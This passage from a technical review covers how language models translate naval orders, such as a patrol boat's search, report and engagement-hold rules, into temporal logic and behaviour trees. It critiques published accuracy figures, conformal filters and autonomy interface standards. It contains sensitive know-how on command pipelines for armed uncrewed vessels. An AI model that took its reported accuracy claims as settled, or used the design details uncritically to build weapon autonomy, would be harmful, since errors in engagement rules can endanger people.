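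A syntax check rejects a malformed formula, such as one with a missing bracket. A semantic check looks for formulas that no log could satisfy or that every log satisfies, but it can miss contradictions that depend on physical facts. Suppose the model turns "be home before dark" into "always home". That contradicts the order to search cell 12, but a logic tool treats "home" and "cell 12" as unrelated names and finds no conflict unless an engineer has added a rule that the boat can't be in both places at once.

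A specification that fails a check is then repaired. The repair can be as small as restoring a missing bracket, but it can also change what the officer asked for, for example by moving a deadline that the boat cannot meet.

None of these steps would catch a bracketing error that leaves the formula well formed. If the model writes G p4 → F p3 instead of G (p4 → F p3), the reporting rule applies only if a landing craft is in view at every moment of the mission. A boat that sees none for one minute doesn't have to report at all. The formula still parses, every name in it exists, and some logs satisfy it while others don't.

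### From templates to language models

Early translators accepted only restricted English or matched sentences to templates (English, Simon and colleagues, *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, 2025). Users had to learn the restricted form, and templates needed many examples from each field. Three systems from 2022 and 2023 used large language models. Lang2LTL had a model replace each phrase with a short descriptive name, a step called lifting. NL2TL lifted phrases to numbered placeholders, then passed the sentence to a smaller model trained for translation. The third system, nl2spec, translated an order piece by piece, without lifting, and let the user correct the pieces.

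### Constraining the grammar

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. NL2TL's translation model chooses among 32,182 tokens. English and colleagues built a system called GraFT that keeps track of its position in the formula and sets the score of every token that the grammar forbids there to minus infinity. Between 1 and 20 tokens remain. If z is a token's score, the probability of an allowed token v is

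p′(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over allowed tokens only.

After "G (p4 → F", for example, the grammar allows a proposition, a "not", an opening bracket or another temporal operator, but no closing bracket. The finished formula therefore parses. But the grammar allows both "G (p4 → F p3)" and "G (p4 → F p7)", and it does not affect which one the model writes. The second formula requires the boat to engage after every sighting of a landing craft.

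GraFT applies the same restriction during training. English and colleagues prove that this never increases the training loss, −log p′(y) for the correct token y, because the sum in the denominator of p′(y) has fewer terms. The result holds by construction, so it is weak evidence of better translation. They argue more convincingly that the model no longer has to learn to avoid tokens that the grammar already excludes.

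For lifting, GraFT uses BERT, an older kind of language model that labels each word of a sentence instead of writing a new sentence. Each word gets the number of its proposition, or 0 if it belongs to none. Chatbot-style models tend to rewrite the sentence as they lift it, and in one example GPT-4o dropped the word "eventually". GraFT also handles many pronouns by giving them the same number as the words they refer to. In an order to redirect an asset and follow if "it" leaves, "asset" and "it" get the same number. The patrol order has eight propositions, and on sentences with 6 to 10, BERT lifted at least 96% correctly and GPT-4 between 80% and 83%.

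The tests used three collections of robot commands, CW, GLTL and Navigation. The trained systems learned from 2,000 examples, and each collection supplied 1,000 test sentences.

| System | Models used | CW (%) | GLTL (%) | Navigation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nl2spec | GPT-4o-mini | 78.6 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| NL2TL | GPT-4 and T5 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 90.0 |
| GraFT | BERT and T5 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.1 |

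These scores are less impressive than they look. The collections' 20,362 sentences share at most 369 distinct formulas, and CW has only 39, so a system can do well by recognising familiar patterns in new wording. When GraFT was trained on two collections and tested on the third, its accuracy was 63% on CW, 41% on GLTL and 21% on Navigation, still higher than NL2TL's each time. Unfamiliar material only partly explains these low scores, because accuracy in the same experiment was just 48% to 73% on the collections used for training. The commercial models in the comparison date from 2023 and 2024, so the table doesn't show how a current one would do.

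### An intermediate language

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) used much harder material and got much lower scores. Its model writes in stilted English, such as "always, if found, then eventually, report", and a conventional parser converts this into G (found → F report). Each operator has one keyword, so any mistake in meaning must come from the model. The printed conversion rules contain no brackets, which would make "always, p and q" ambiguous between G p ∧ q and G (p ∧ q). The working tool evidently has brackets, because its repair module fixes unbalanced ones. An officer who read a version without them could not tell which formula was meant.

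Spot, a software library for temporal logic, then tests whether each formula is satisfiable and non-trivial. If a formula fails, a repair module tries small edits, such as inserting a bracket or changing "eventual" to "eventually". If those don't work, a neural network trained on faulty formulas edits the formula's structure, and the tool rejects any formula it can't fix. Quansah and Bonnah also used the checks in training, rewarding the model for output that parsed and passed and penalising it for output that needed repair.

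Their dataset contains 218,871 pairs of requirements and formulas from thirteen fields, including aerospace, robotics and medical devices, with a definition of every proposition. They held back a tenth for testing. The tool's formula was logically equivalent to the reference in 27.8% of cases. With five worked examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 15.4%, GPT-4o 14.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12.9%. All three models date from 2024, two years before the paper. NL2TL, which scored 90% or more on the robot commands, scored 6.8% on this test. Most of the gap between GraFT's 99% and this tool's 28% is therefore probably due to the different test material.

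Removing one part of the tool at a time shows what each contributes:

| Part removed | Output that parses (%) | Output equivalent to the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 27.8 |
| Grammar-constrained decoding | 86.8 | 25.3 |
| Repair module | 83.2 | 24.1 |
| Definitions of propositions | 92.8 | 19.3 |
| Checks as a training reward | 89.4 | 18.2 |
| Intermediate language | 78.4 | 16.7 |

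Constrained decoding raised the share of formulas that parse by seven points but the share of correct ones by only two and a half. Quansah and Bonnah call the training reward the largest single contribution, although in their own figures, performance drops more without the intermediate language than without the reward. Part of that drop comes from constrained decoding being switched off at the same time. They considered it infeasible for raw LTL, but GraFT uses it with raw LTL.

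The automatic checks caught 28.4% of the wrong formulas, and a formula that passed every check was right about one time in three. The catch rate is doubtful, because the error analysis implies that about 9% of all output was self-contradictory, while the main results imply 3%. Among 100 wrong formulas that passed, 41 had an operator with the wrong scope, like the misplaced bracket in the reporting rule. Another 28 confused similar operators, such as the strict and weak forms of "until". The order "engage nothing until I confirm it" depends on that distinction.

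### Solver feedback and repair

Most translators handle only true-or-false propositions, according to *ReasonSTL* (2026). A translator for STL must also get units, thresholds and time conversions right. To turn "before dark" into minute 420, it needs the boat's departure time and the time of sunset.

Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation*, trained a very small model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to write STL for drones. They took 20,000 pairs of sentences and formulas from the NL2TL dataset and had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write out the reasoning from each sentence to its formula. They trained the small model on these examples, then rewarded it for valid syntax and for textual overlap with the reference formula. Overlap is a crude measure, since changing "always" to "eventually" alters only one symbol but can greatly change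 a rule's meaning. The final test counted only exact matches.

The model scored 98.0% on 4,000 unseen sentences, and a version trained without the written reasoning scored 93.3%. A fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 94.8%, a fine-tuned T5 scored 93.1%, and Qwen2.5 with no special training scored 45.2%. Ping and colleagues claim a gain of 5.8 points over the version without reasoning, but the difference between these scores is 4.7 points. They did not compare the model with a leading commercial one, and Llama 2 was almost three years old at the time.

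One of their showcase orders tells a drone to avoid two obstacles, reach a goal and, "along the way", reach one of two intermediate targets. The translation is:

```
(F[0,T] target1 ∨ F[0,T] target2) ∧ F[0,T] goal ∧ G[0,T] ¬obstacle1 ∧ G[0,T] ¬obstacle2
```

This formula doesn't require the drone to reach the target before the goal. The drone happened to visit them in the intended order, but a route that went to the goal first would also have satisfied the formula.

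The more original part of the work is how it handles an order that no route can satisfy. The planner combines the formula with the drone's limits on speed and acceleration in a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which yes-or-no variables record whether each part of the formula holds at each moment. If the problem has no solution, the solver extracts a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold, and the software traces them back to parts of the formula. A language model then receives the original order, the formula and the conflict. For each conflict, it may choose only whether to loosen the time limit or the condition itself, such as the size of the goal area, and the solver calculates by how much. The model never receives the rules about obstacles and no-fly zones, so it cannot loosen them.

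Ping and colleagues present one repair, in which a drone had 20 seconds to reach a goal behind an obstacle, too little time for the detour. The model chose to loosen the time limit, and the solver extended it to 30 seconds. One example can't show how often the model's choice would match the operator's. The researchers also flew a DJI Matrice 300 over three search areas and around five no-fly zones. The language model and planner ran on the ground and sent the route by radio.

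If the patrol boat could not finish its search in time, the same procedure might move its return from 20:00 to 20:40. The loop has no step where the officer approves the change, though returning before dark may have mattered more to the officer than searching the last few cells. Designers would also have to add the hold on engagement to the protected list, alongside obstacles and exclusion zones.

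### Code, questions and paraphrases

A model can write program code instead of a formula, using calls such as always(avoid(zone)), and leave a library to assemble the correctly bracketed formula. LTLCodeGen, a 2025 system cited in *NeuroSTAR* (2026), uses code generation to produce temporal logic for robots. *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) describes Code-BT, which has a model write Python under fixed rules and converts the result into a behaviour tree. This approach rules out broken syntax and, if the library is closed, undefined commands, but the model can still call the wrong function.

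In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) break translation into questions with predefined answers and train a classifier to pick among them, instead of generating the specification freely. For the patrol order, one question might be whether "stay out of" describes something to reach, to avoid or to wait for. The method is meant for robots with little computing power and no usable cloud connection, so it would suit a boat under jamming. Schön and colleagues report that it works for propositions and temporal patterns that were absent from training.

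Restricting the output can't reveal what the officer meant by "it". The system can settle this by asking whether each contact needs its own confirmation, but only if it notices the ambiguity. It can also explain its translation and let the officer object. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers two aids for readers who don't know the logic: short explanations that match parts of the requirement to parts of the formula, and timeline drawings. The drawings have an advantage because software produces them from the formula itself, whereas a model that has misplaced a bracket may explain the formula it should have written. Conformal methods, such as the one in *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), use statistics to decide which translations to withhold.

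### Behaviour trees

The same techniques apply when the output is a behaviour tree. In *BTGenBot-2*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to write trees from a task description and a list of the robot's actions. They started with 570 usable trees from open-source robotics projects. GPT-4o-mini wrote variants of these, then variants of the variants, for a total of 5,204 trees, and added a description of each. The training trees average about eleven nodes, roughly the size of the patrol boat's tree.

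A validator rejects any tree that is malformed or contains an action missing from the robot's list, and the model then generates another. If an action fails during the mission and the tree has no fallback for it, the software sends the model a record of the failure and prompts it for a new subtree. The validator checks this subtree before the robot runs it, but no person has ordered or approved it. Even with a strict validator, a patrol boat with this feature would have a model aboard that could change the plan during the mission.

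Izzo and colleagues tested the system on 52 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks of their own design. "With recovery" means with both the validator and the mechanism for replacing subtrees.

| Model | No example in the prompt (%) | One example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BTGenBot-2 | 84.6 | 92.4 |
| BTGenBot-2 with recovery | 90.4 | 98.1 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 71.2 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 65.4 | 84.6 |
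| Claude Opus 4.1 with recovery | 76.9 | 88.5 |

The commercial models were about six months old when the paper appeared. They had no training in this tree format, and a single example raised both their scores to 84.6%, so unfamiliar conventions partly explain why they scored lower without one. They did worst on the sixteen hard tasks. Without an example, GPT-5 Thinking completed five of these and Claude Opus 4.1 completed four, while BTGenBot-2 completed twelve. BTGenBot-2 is also small and needs only 5 to 11 seconds per tree on an old consumer graphics card, so it could run on board a vehicle.

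A valid tree may still fail at its task. In *Automatic Robot Task Planning by Integrating Large Language Model with Genetic Programming*, Kobilov and Lan (2025) therefore run each tree from GPT-4o in simulation and score it. A tree gains points for picking up and placing a cube and loses points for distance, time and size. An evolutionary algorithm then recombines the better trees. A simulation could expose the patrol tree that waits for an acknowledgement until after dark, but only if the simulation included jamming.

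### Contracts and tool calls

Salfity and colleagues moved the list of permitted actions out of the prompt and into the robot. Their robot publishes a "contract" that covers the whole tree. It lists the robot's skills, the type of each parameter, the control nodes that a tree may contain and, optionally, templates for common patterns. Each skill also states when it counts as running, successful or failed. An entry for the patrol boat might read:

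```
skill:       report_contact
parameters:  contact (number), class (one of eight)
running:     waiting for an acknowledgement
success:     acknowledgement received
failure:     no acknowledgement after five minutes
```

The language model runs inside a coding agent, a program that lets it call tools and correct its output. Four of its five tools read the skills, control nodes, templates and known place names, and the fifth submits a tree. The robot's software checks that the tree parses and uses only permitted control nodes, that every action is a listed skill, and that every parameter has the right type. If a check fails, the software returns specific errors, and the agent may retry up to five times. The model can choose and arrange skills and fill in their parameters, but it has no command for changing how a skill works or for driving the motors directly.

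As with any restricted tool-call interface, the receiving program limits what the model can do by rejecting anything that doesn't match a listed command and its declared types. An argument that accepts free text would weaken this limit.

The check covers only the tree's form, not whether its actions make sense in sequence. A tree that tells a robot to grasp an object while it is already holding one passes the check and then fails in operation. Salfity and colleagues measured both validity and task completion on 110 simulated household tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller, open Gemma 4, both much newer than the models in the temporal-logic studies. With templates, all of Sonnet's trees were valid at the first attempt and 106 completed the task. Gemma produced 99 valid trees at the first attempt and completed 91 tasks. Without templates, Gemma still produced 97 valid trees at the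 first attempt but completed only 55 tasks. Most of the failures came from searches with a fallback location, whose structure Gemma could not build reliably without a template. In 14 tasks on a wheeled robot, both models always reached a valid tree within the permitted retries, and templates made little difference. The study did not include a rival system.

The models handled impossible requests less well. Salfity and colleagues gave them ten orders that no listed skill could fulfil. In simulation, Sonnet declined seven and Gemma declined five. On the physical robot, each declined seven. In most other cases, the agent built a valid tree for something similar. For example, when told to call the elevator, it had the robot drive there and wait. Similarly, if a patrol boat without a loudhailer were ordered to warn off a fishing vessel, it might receive a valid tree that brings it alongside the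 vessel.

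## How often is the translation right, and can the system tell?

Published accuracy figures for translators range from under 30% to nearly 100%. Researchers test on different material and mark the answers differently.

### Three ways to mark a formula

Exact match counts a formula as right only if it is identical, symbol for symbol, to a reference formula. This is easy to compute but too strict. G ¬zone and ¬F zone both keep the patrol boat out of the fishing zone, but if one is the reference, the other scores zero.

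Under logical equivalence, a formula is right if it accepts exactly the same traces as the reference. Schön and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that the output is logically equivalent to the formula the user intended. Software can decide equivalence for LTL, but only if both formulas use the same propositions. If the reference has "zone" and the translator writes "fishing_area", the software treats them as unrelated. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) concerns a logic of what groups of agents can achieve together. Partly because of this naming problem, it uses another language model to judge whether answers that aren't exact matches have the same meaning as the reference, and that model can also be wrong.

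Trace agreement checks a formula against example logs. VLTL-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, supplies two logs for every order, and a formula passes if it accepts the log that obeys the order and rejects the one that breaks it. This is the most lenient measure, because a wrong formula can also classify both logs correctly. Suppose that in the good log the boat finds a landing craft and reports it, and in the bad log it finds one and never reports. The correct formula, G (found → F report), passes, but so does F found → F report, which lets the boat report the first landing craft and ignore all the others.

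All three measures assume that the order has one correct meaning. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot told to avoid a region until it reaches a street "while delivering" something. Two formulas with different meanings fit the sentence, but the paper's answer key accepts only one. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) instead has GPT-5.4 Thinking list every reading of an ambiguous sentence and compares the list with readings people found by hand.

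### VLTL-Bench

English and colleagues built VLTL-Bench to score lifting, translation and grounding separately. They started with 43 templates, 36 from nl2spec and seven new. Each template links a sentence pattern to an LTL formula and a pair of logs. A program fills the template with actions and objects from one of three scenarios (search and rescue, traffic lights and a warehouse) and varies the wording. GPT-4o then removes sentences that make no sense. The warehouse scenario has 80 kinds of everyday object, often described indirectly. For example, a bench becomes a "long chair" and a wine glass becomes a "glass for alcoholic beverage".

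The best scores at each step, in per cent, were:

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting (overlap with the correct phrases) | 94.4 | 96.6 | 93.1 |
| Translation of correctly lifted sentences | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grounding, single propositions | 82.3 | 69.5 | 34.4 |
| Grounding, every proposition in an order | 68.6 | 51.4 | 13.0 |
| End to end | 54.4 | 60.1 | 46.2 |

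NL2TL's small trained model achieved the perfect translation scores. English and colleagues acknowledge that using only 43 templates is a limitation, because it leaves few patterns to learn. nl2spec, using GPT-4.1-mini without special training, translated 88% to 92% of the same sentences correctly.

Grounding was much worse. English and colleagues gave the models either nine worked examples drawn from all three scenarios, or three examples and the scenario's full list of actions and objects. With the list, the best warehouse score for single propositions rose from 24% to 34%, but the best traffic-light score fell from 70% to 45%. Some of the difficulty comes from artificial wording, such as "glass for alcoholic beverage" for a wine glass, but officers may well use indirect descriptions too, such as "one of those ramp boats" for a landing craft.

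The end-to-end scores cannot measure whether the final formulas were correct. A formula is correct only if every proposition in it is grounded correctly. That happened for at most 13.0% of warehouse orders, but the warehouse end-to-end score is 46.2%. The end-to-end table probably repeats the results of the trace test, since eight of its nine figures are identical to the trace scores and the ninth is 60.1 instead of 60.8.

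The warehouse figure also comes from the prompt with nine examples, which grounded no more than 7.8% of whole orders correctly. Unless the grounding test was too strict, at least five out of six warehouse formulas that passed contained a wrong proposition. Such a formula can still pass when the two logs differ in some other respect. For example, if a translator turned "landing craft" into "ferry" but got the fishing zone right, its formula would pass whenever the bad log broke only the rule about the zone. The trace test also started from correctly lifted sentences, so its scores don't reflect lifting errors.

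### How errors compound

An order is right only if all its propositions are. If a system grounds each proposition correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the share of four-proposition orders it gets right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

For the patrol order, which has eight placeholders, the figure is 66%. To get 95% of such orders right, the system would need to ground each proposition correctly 99.4% of the time.

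Real errors may cluster, which reduces the effect. In the search-and-rescue scenario, 82.3% of single propositions were right. If errors were independent, 68% of orders with two propositions and 56% of those with three would be correct. In fact, 68.6% of orders were correct, although the sample orders that English and colleagues print have two or three propositions each. Some orders seem to have had several mistakes while others had none.

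### Newer models

VLTL-Bench tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which are all small or old by the standards of late 2026. Later work achieved large gains in grounding by changing the method. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) turns grounding into a choice from a list. The system first picks a predicate, such as "report", and then fills in its arguments from the constants of the right type. If a boat command takes one of eight classes and one of forty search cells, GinSign chooses once among eight and once among forty, instead of once among 320 combinations. The list is part of the model's input, so engineers can replace it without retraining the model.

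GinSign's final formulas, with groundings included, were logically equivalent to the reference in 95.5% of cases, 1.4 times the previous best. Logical equivalence is a stricter measure than VLTL-Bench's trace test, so the scores aren't directly comparable. GinSign assigns something from the list to every phrase, so if an order mentioned an object the detector doesn't cover, it would substitute a listed class instead of rejecting the order.

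General-purpose models have not overtaken models trained for the task in the same way. *SCP-NL2TL* (August 2026) gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples and tested it on already-lifted sentences from the NL2TL dataset. About 48% of GPT-5.2's STL formulas were wrong, compared with about 2% for a far smaller and older T5 model trained on the dataset.

Much of that gap probably reflects the dataset's conventions more than a failure to understand English. One test sentence requires that if p1 holds then p2 holds, and that "this scenario" always hold "for the first 3 to 12 time units". GPT-5.2 wrote G[3,12] (p1 → p2). The reference formula is G (p1 → G[3,12] p2), which restarts the clock each time p1 occurs. GPT-5.2's formula arguably fits the sentence better. The dataset also gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions, so no translator could get all of them right. A navy has its own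 conventions, and a model that hasn't learned them could be wrong just as often.

Schön and colleagues compared their question-answering classifier with 25 language models that can run on local hardware. On a new set of orders for a mine rover, the most accurate language model made 3.6 times as many errors as the classifier. They point out that designers can fix in advance which formulas a translator can produce, but can estimate its accuracy only by testing it. A classifier whose options don't include the weak form of "until" will always mistranslate "engage nothing until I confirm it".

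### Conformal prediction

A translator that makes mistakes is less dangerous if it can flag doubtful cases. Asking a language model how sure it is doesn't reliably identify them, because models often report high confidence in wrong answers. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that converts a rough measure of doubt into a guarantee.

Suppose engineers have 99 past orders whose correct translations they know. For each order they compute a nonconformity score, which is high if the model rated the correct translation as unlikely. If a new order comes from the same source, the score of its correct translation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The engineers therefore use the 95th-lowest past score as a threshold and keep every candidate translation that scores no higher. The resulting "prediction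 set" contains the correct translation at least 95% of the time.

In general, with n past orders and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The argument holds even for a poor model, which only produces larger sets, with more wrong candidates alongside the right one. But it requires exchangeability, meaning that the new order could be shuffled in among the past ones without any statistical difference.

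### Asking for help

ConformalNL2LTL uses prediction sets to decide when to consult someone. It builds a formula one symbol at a time, asking GPT-4o ten times at each step for the next operator or proposition. It merges answers that differ only in wording, such as "box" and "package", and uses each answer's frequency as a measure of confidence. It discards any answer whose frequency is below the calibrated cut-off.

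Suppose the formula so far is "(¬engage U", and GPT-4o returns "confirm_this_contact" seven times and "confirm_any" three times. Both answers pass a cut-off of 20%. The system then gives the same question to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and keeps only the answers that pass for both models. If one answer remains, the translation continues. If several remain, the user chooses, and if none remain, the translation stops.

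A guarantee for each symbol separately would not carry over to the whole formula, because errors compound. If each of twenty symbols were independently right 95% of the time, the formula would be right only 36% of the time. Sundarsingh and colleagues give each past order a single score, which depends on the lowest frequency that either model gave to a correct symbol at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole formula.

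The researchers tested the method on delivery and transport orders from a set of 1,000 that they had written. In each of ten runs, they calibrated it on 200 orders and tested it on 20 others.

| Target success rate (%) | Measured success rate (%) | Orders that needed the user (%) | Orders that needed the user, with no second model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 94.4 | 0 | 30 |
| 97 | 96.8 | 2.5 | 36 |
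| 99 | 99.2 | 4 | 36.5 |

A version that always took GPT-4o's most frequent answer, without calibration or help, was right 87.4% of the time. The second model is useful because it resolves most doubts that would otherwise reach the user. But 200 test orders are too few to confirm a 99% success rate precisely, because one extra mistake changes the result by half a percentage point. The guarantee also assumes that users choose the correct symbol whenever it is among the options, and an officer who doesn't read temporal logic might not. Most of the models' errors were misplaced brackets.

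### Accepting or abstaining

SCP-NL2TL leaves the translator unchanged and adds a filter that accepts or withholds the finished formula. The filter combines two scores. The first comes from back-translation, in which GPT-5.2 translates the formula back into English and GPT-5.4 compares the result with the original order. GPT-5.4 gives separate marks out of 100 for logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. For the disputed formula G[3,12] (p1 → p2), the marks were 95, 70, 40 and 68. They averaged about 68%, which gave a doubt score of 0.32.

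Back-translation could expose the bracket error in the reporting rule. The formula G found → F report would translate back to "if a landing craft is in view at every moment, the boat eventually reports", which clearly differs from "report any landing craft".

The second score measures inconsistency. The translator translates the same order five times, and the score is the share of formulas outside the largest group of equivalent ones. Consistency alone is weak evidence that a translation is right, because 37.5% of the translator's STL formulas were still wrong when they agreed with one another. The filter averages the two scores because they tend to miss different errors.

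Engineers then set a limit, α, on the joint risk, which is the probability that a formula is both accepted and wrong. From n past orders with known translations, they choose the highest threshold on the doubt score that satisfies

```
(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α
```

With 200 past orders and a limit of 10%, the threshold may let through 19 wrong formulas, since (19 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just under 10%. The added 1s account for the new order, whose formula might also be wrong. If even the strictest threshold lets through too many errors, the system withholds every formula.

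How many formulas a filter can accept depends on how well its scores separate right formulas from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong formula gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. SpaTiaL, in the last row, is a logic for spatial relations such as "inside" and "touching".

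| Language and translator | Wrong before filtering (%) | AUROC | Accepted at 10% joint risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL, GPT-5.2 | 48 | 0.706 | 34.7 |
| LTL, GPT-5.2 | 50 to 65 | 0.712 | 0 |
| SpaTiaL, Llama 3 trained for the task | 15 | 0.920 | 88.9 |

For STL, a filter that picked formulas at random could accept about 21% of orders within the same limit, and a perfect one could accept 62%. The actual filter accepted 34.7%, which is closer to the random figure. The LTL translator made so many errors that no threshold met the limit when the engineers pooled orders of all lengths. The shortest LTL orders, with at most two propositions, had the highest error rate, 65%. Nearly all the errors on these short orders were confused operators or wrong scope, which back-translation and consistency both detected poorly.

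A limit on joint risk is easy to misread because it covers all orders received, including those withheld, while an officer mainly wants to know how often an accepted formula is wrong. That rate is the joint risk divided by the share of orders accepted. If joint risk is limited to 5% and half of all orders are accepted, up to 10% of accepted formulas may be wrong. For STL, a 10% limit with 34.7% of orders accepted means that up to 29% of accepted formulas may be wrong. That is lower than the 48% without a filter, but far too high for an armed boat.

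The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set can perform worse than the guaranteed rate. It counts all errors equally, whether the boat sends a report twice or fires before the officer confirms.

### When orders don't resemble the calibration data

Both methods lose their guarantee if new orders differ from the ones used for calibration. Sundarsingh and colleagues measured the effect by calibrating on delivery orders and testing on orders for communication, conversation with people, and exploration. With a target of 95%, the success rate fell to 79.5%. With a target of 99%, it fell to 84.5%, which made the error rate about fifteen times the permitted one. At the 95% target, the system got about one order in five wrong but asked the user for help with only 3.5% of orders. In most of the failures, the correct symbol was missing from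 one or both models' prediction sets, so the user could not have chosen it.

SCP-NL2TL adds a check for unfamiliar orders. It converts each order into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures its distance from the nearest known orders, and withholds the order if that distance is unusually large. In tests where only the number of propositions changed, the check reduced joint risk from 12.3% to 7.6% in one case, bringing it below the 10% limit. In another, the risk stayed at 15.1% because orders of medium length looked much like the longer ones used for calibration.

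Combat could easily produce a larger shift than either test. Engineers would probably collect calibration orders in exercises, from officers with time to phrase them fully. Under fire, the same officers might speak in fragments, use place names invented that morning, or give kinds of order absent from training. The enemy also influences which orders are needed, and has good reason to create situations the exercises left out.

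More calibration data would help, especially if engineers calibrated orders to engage separately from the rest. Under the threshold rule, certifying a joint risk of 1% for orders to engage requires at least 99 examples with verified translations, and certifying 0.1% requires at least 999, even if the filter accepts no wrong formula among them.

VLTL-Bench, ConformalNL2LTL and SCP-NL2TL all start from written sentences about subjects such as warehouses and deliveries, so their figures don't include speech-recognition errors or measure performance on military phrasing. The closest match to military phrasing is the communication tasks that Sundarsingh and colleagues used, such as sending sensor data once another agent confirms. Back-translation also can't detect speech-recognition errors, because it compares the formula with the transcript, not with what the officer said. A faithful translation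 of a misheard order, such as "stay out in the fishing zone", will get a low doubt score, and the filter will probably accept it.

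## What software and standards carry out the specification?

Several layers of conventional software turn an approved specification into movements of the boat's rudder, with each layer turning a broad instruction into narrower ones. Most of this software predates large language models. Armed forces and industry groups have written standards so that one company's layer can work with another's.

### From mission manager to autopilot

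The mission manager is the top layer. It holds the specification, or a behaviour tree or state machine built from it. It also tracks which parts are complete and selects the next task. If several vehicles share the mission, a task allocator divides the work among them, usually to minimise time or distance. A route planner finds a path for each task on a chart that marks land, shallow water and forbidden areas. Guidance software compares the boat's position with that path and computes a heading and speed, which the autopilot converts into rudder and throttle settings.

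| Layer | Input | Output | Typical rate on a small vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission manager | Specification, vehicle status, events | The current task | On each event, or a few times a second |
| Task allocator | Tasks, available vehicles | Tasks for each vehicle | When a task or vehicle is added or lost |
| Route planner | Start, destination, chart, forbidden areas | A list of waypoints | Once per task, and again if something blocks the route |
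| Guidance | Waypoints, position | Heading and speed | About once to ten times a second |
| Autopilot | Heading and speed | Rudder and throttle | Ten times a second or more |

No general standard sets these rates. A small drone's innermost control loop may run hundreds of times a second because the drone would otherwise tip over.

To search forty cells in an afternoon, the patrol boat's mission manager would issue a task such as "search cell 12" about every ten minutes. The route planner might turn each task into four waypoints. Each layer receives less information than the one above. The route planner has the fishing zone's outline, guidance has only the path, and the autopilot has only a heading and a speed. Engineers can therefore reuse the same autopilot for a fisheries survey and an armed patrol, but the autopilot cannot detect that a heading leads into the fishing zone.

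### The main interfaces

The standards cover different boundaries in this stack.

| Interface | Owner | Main use | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4586 | NATO | Control of uncrewed aircraft from a shared type of ground station | Routes, payload commands, status |
| MAVLink | An open-source project | Small drones | Waypoints, fences, single commands, status |
| JAUS (Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems) | SAE International, an engineering standards body | Military ground robots | Commands for driving, sensors and robot arms |
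| UCI (Universal Command and Control Interface) with Open Mission Systems | US Air Force | Links among aircraft, their equipment and control stations | Tasks, commands and status |
| A-GRA (Autonomy Government Reference Architecture) | US Air Force | Uncrewed combat aircraft | Exchanges between mission software and flight software |
| UMAA (Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture) | US Navy | Uncrewed boats and submarines | Missions, manoeuvres, sensor data, vehicle status |
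| C2SIM (Command and Control Systems to Simulation Systems Interoperation) | Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization | Links between command systems, simulations and robots | Orders, reports, starting positions |

STANAG 4586, whose fourth edition dates from 2017, defines five levels of control over an uncrewed aircraft. A ground station receives the aircraft's sensor data indirectly at the lowest level and controls the whole flight, including launch and recovery, at the highest. A module specific to each aircraft converts the standard's common messages into that aircraft's own commands.

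A-GRA separates the software that decides how to carry out a mission from the software that keeps the aircraft flying, so that the Air Force can buy them from different companies. UMAA does much the same for the Navy and would suit the patrol boat best. Neither includes a proof that the software on each side preserves the meaning of what it receives from the other. A standard message format ensures that both sides interpret "waypoint" in the same way, but a rule that has no corresponding message must be sent another way or it will not reach the other side.

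### Battle Management Language

C2SIM operates at a higher level than the others, because its messages are orders to units. It grew out of Battle Management Language, a project that began around 2000 to write military orders in a form that both officers and simulation software could read. In 2006, Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb proposed a grammar that gives each order a fixed set of slots. Simplified, part of the patrol order would look like this:

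```
task:    search
from:    the officer
to:      patrol boat 1
where:   in the strait
when:    end no later than 20:00
why:     to give warning of a landing
label:   order 1
```

The language could express the deadline directly, and it has a field for purpose, which temporal logic lacks. But a program that receives "to give warning of a landing" can display the phrase to a person even if it has no rules for drawing conclusions from it.

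Battle Management Language is formal in a weaker sense than LTL. Its grammar determines which orders are well formed, and its vocabulary comes from military doctrine, but neither defines which traces satisfy "search". That depends on the receiving simulator or vehicle, so two systems could accept the same order and search the strait differently. C2SIM, which the standards organisation published in 2020, has the same limit. A translator could output C2SIM, but engineers would still have to define each task precisely before they could prove anything about it.

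### The patrol order in MAVLink

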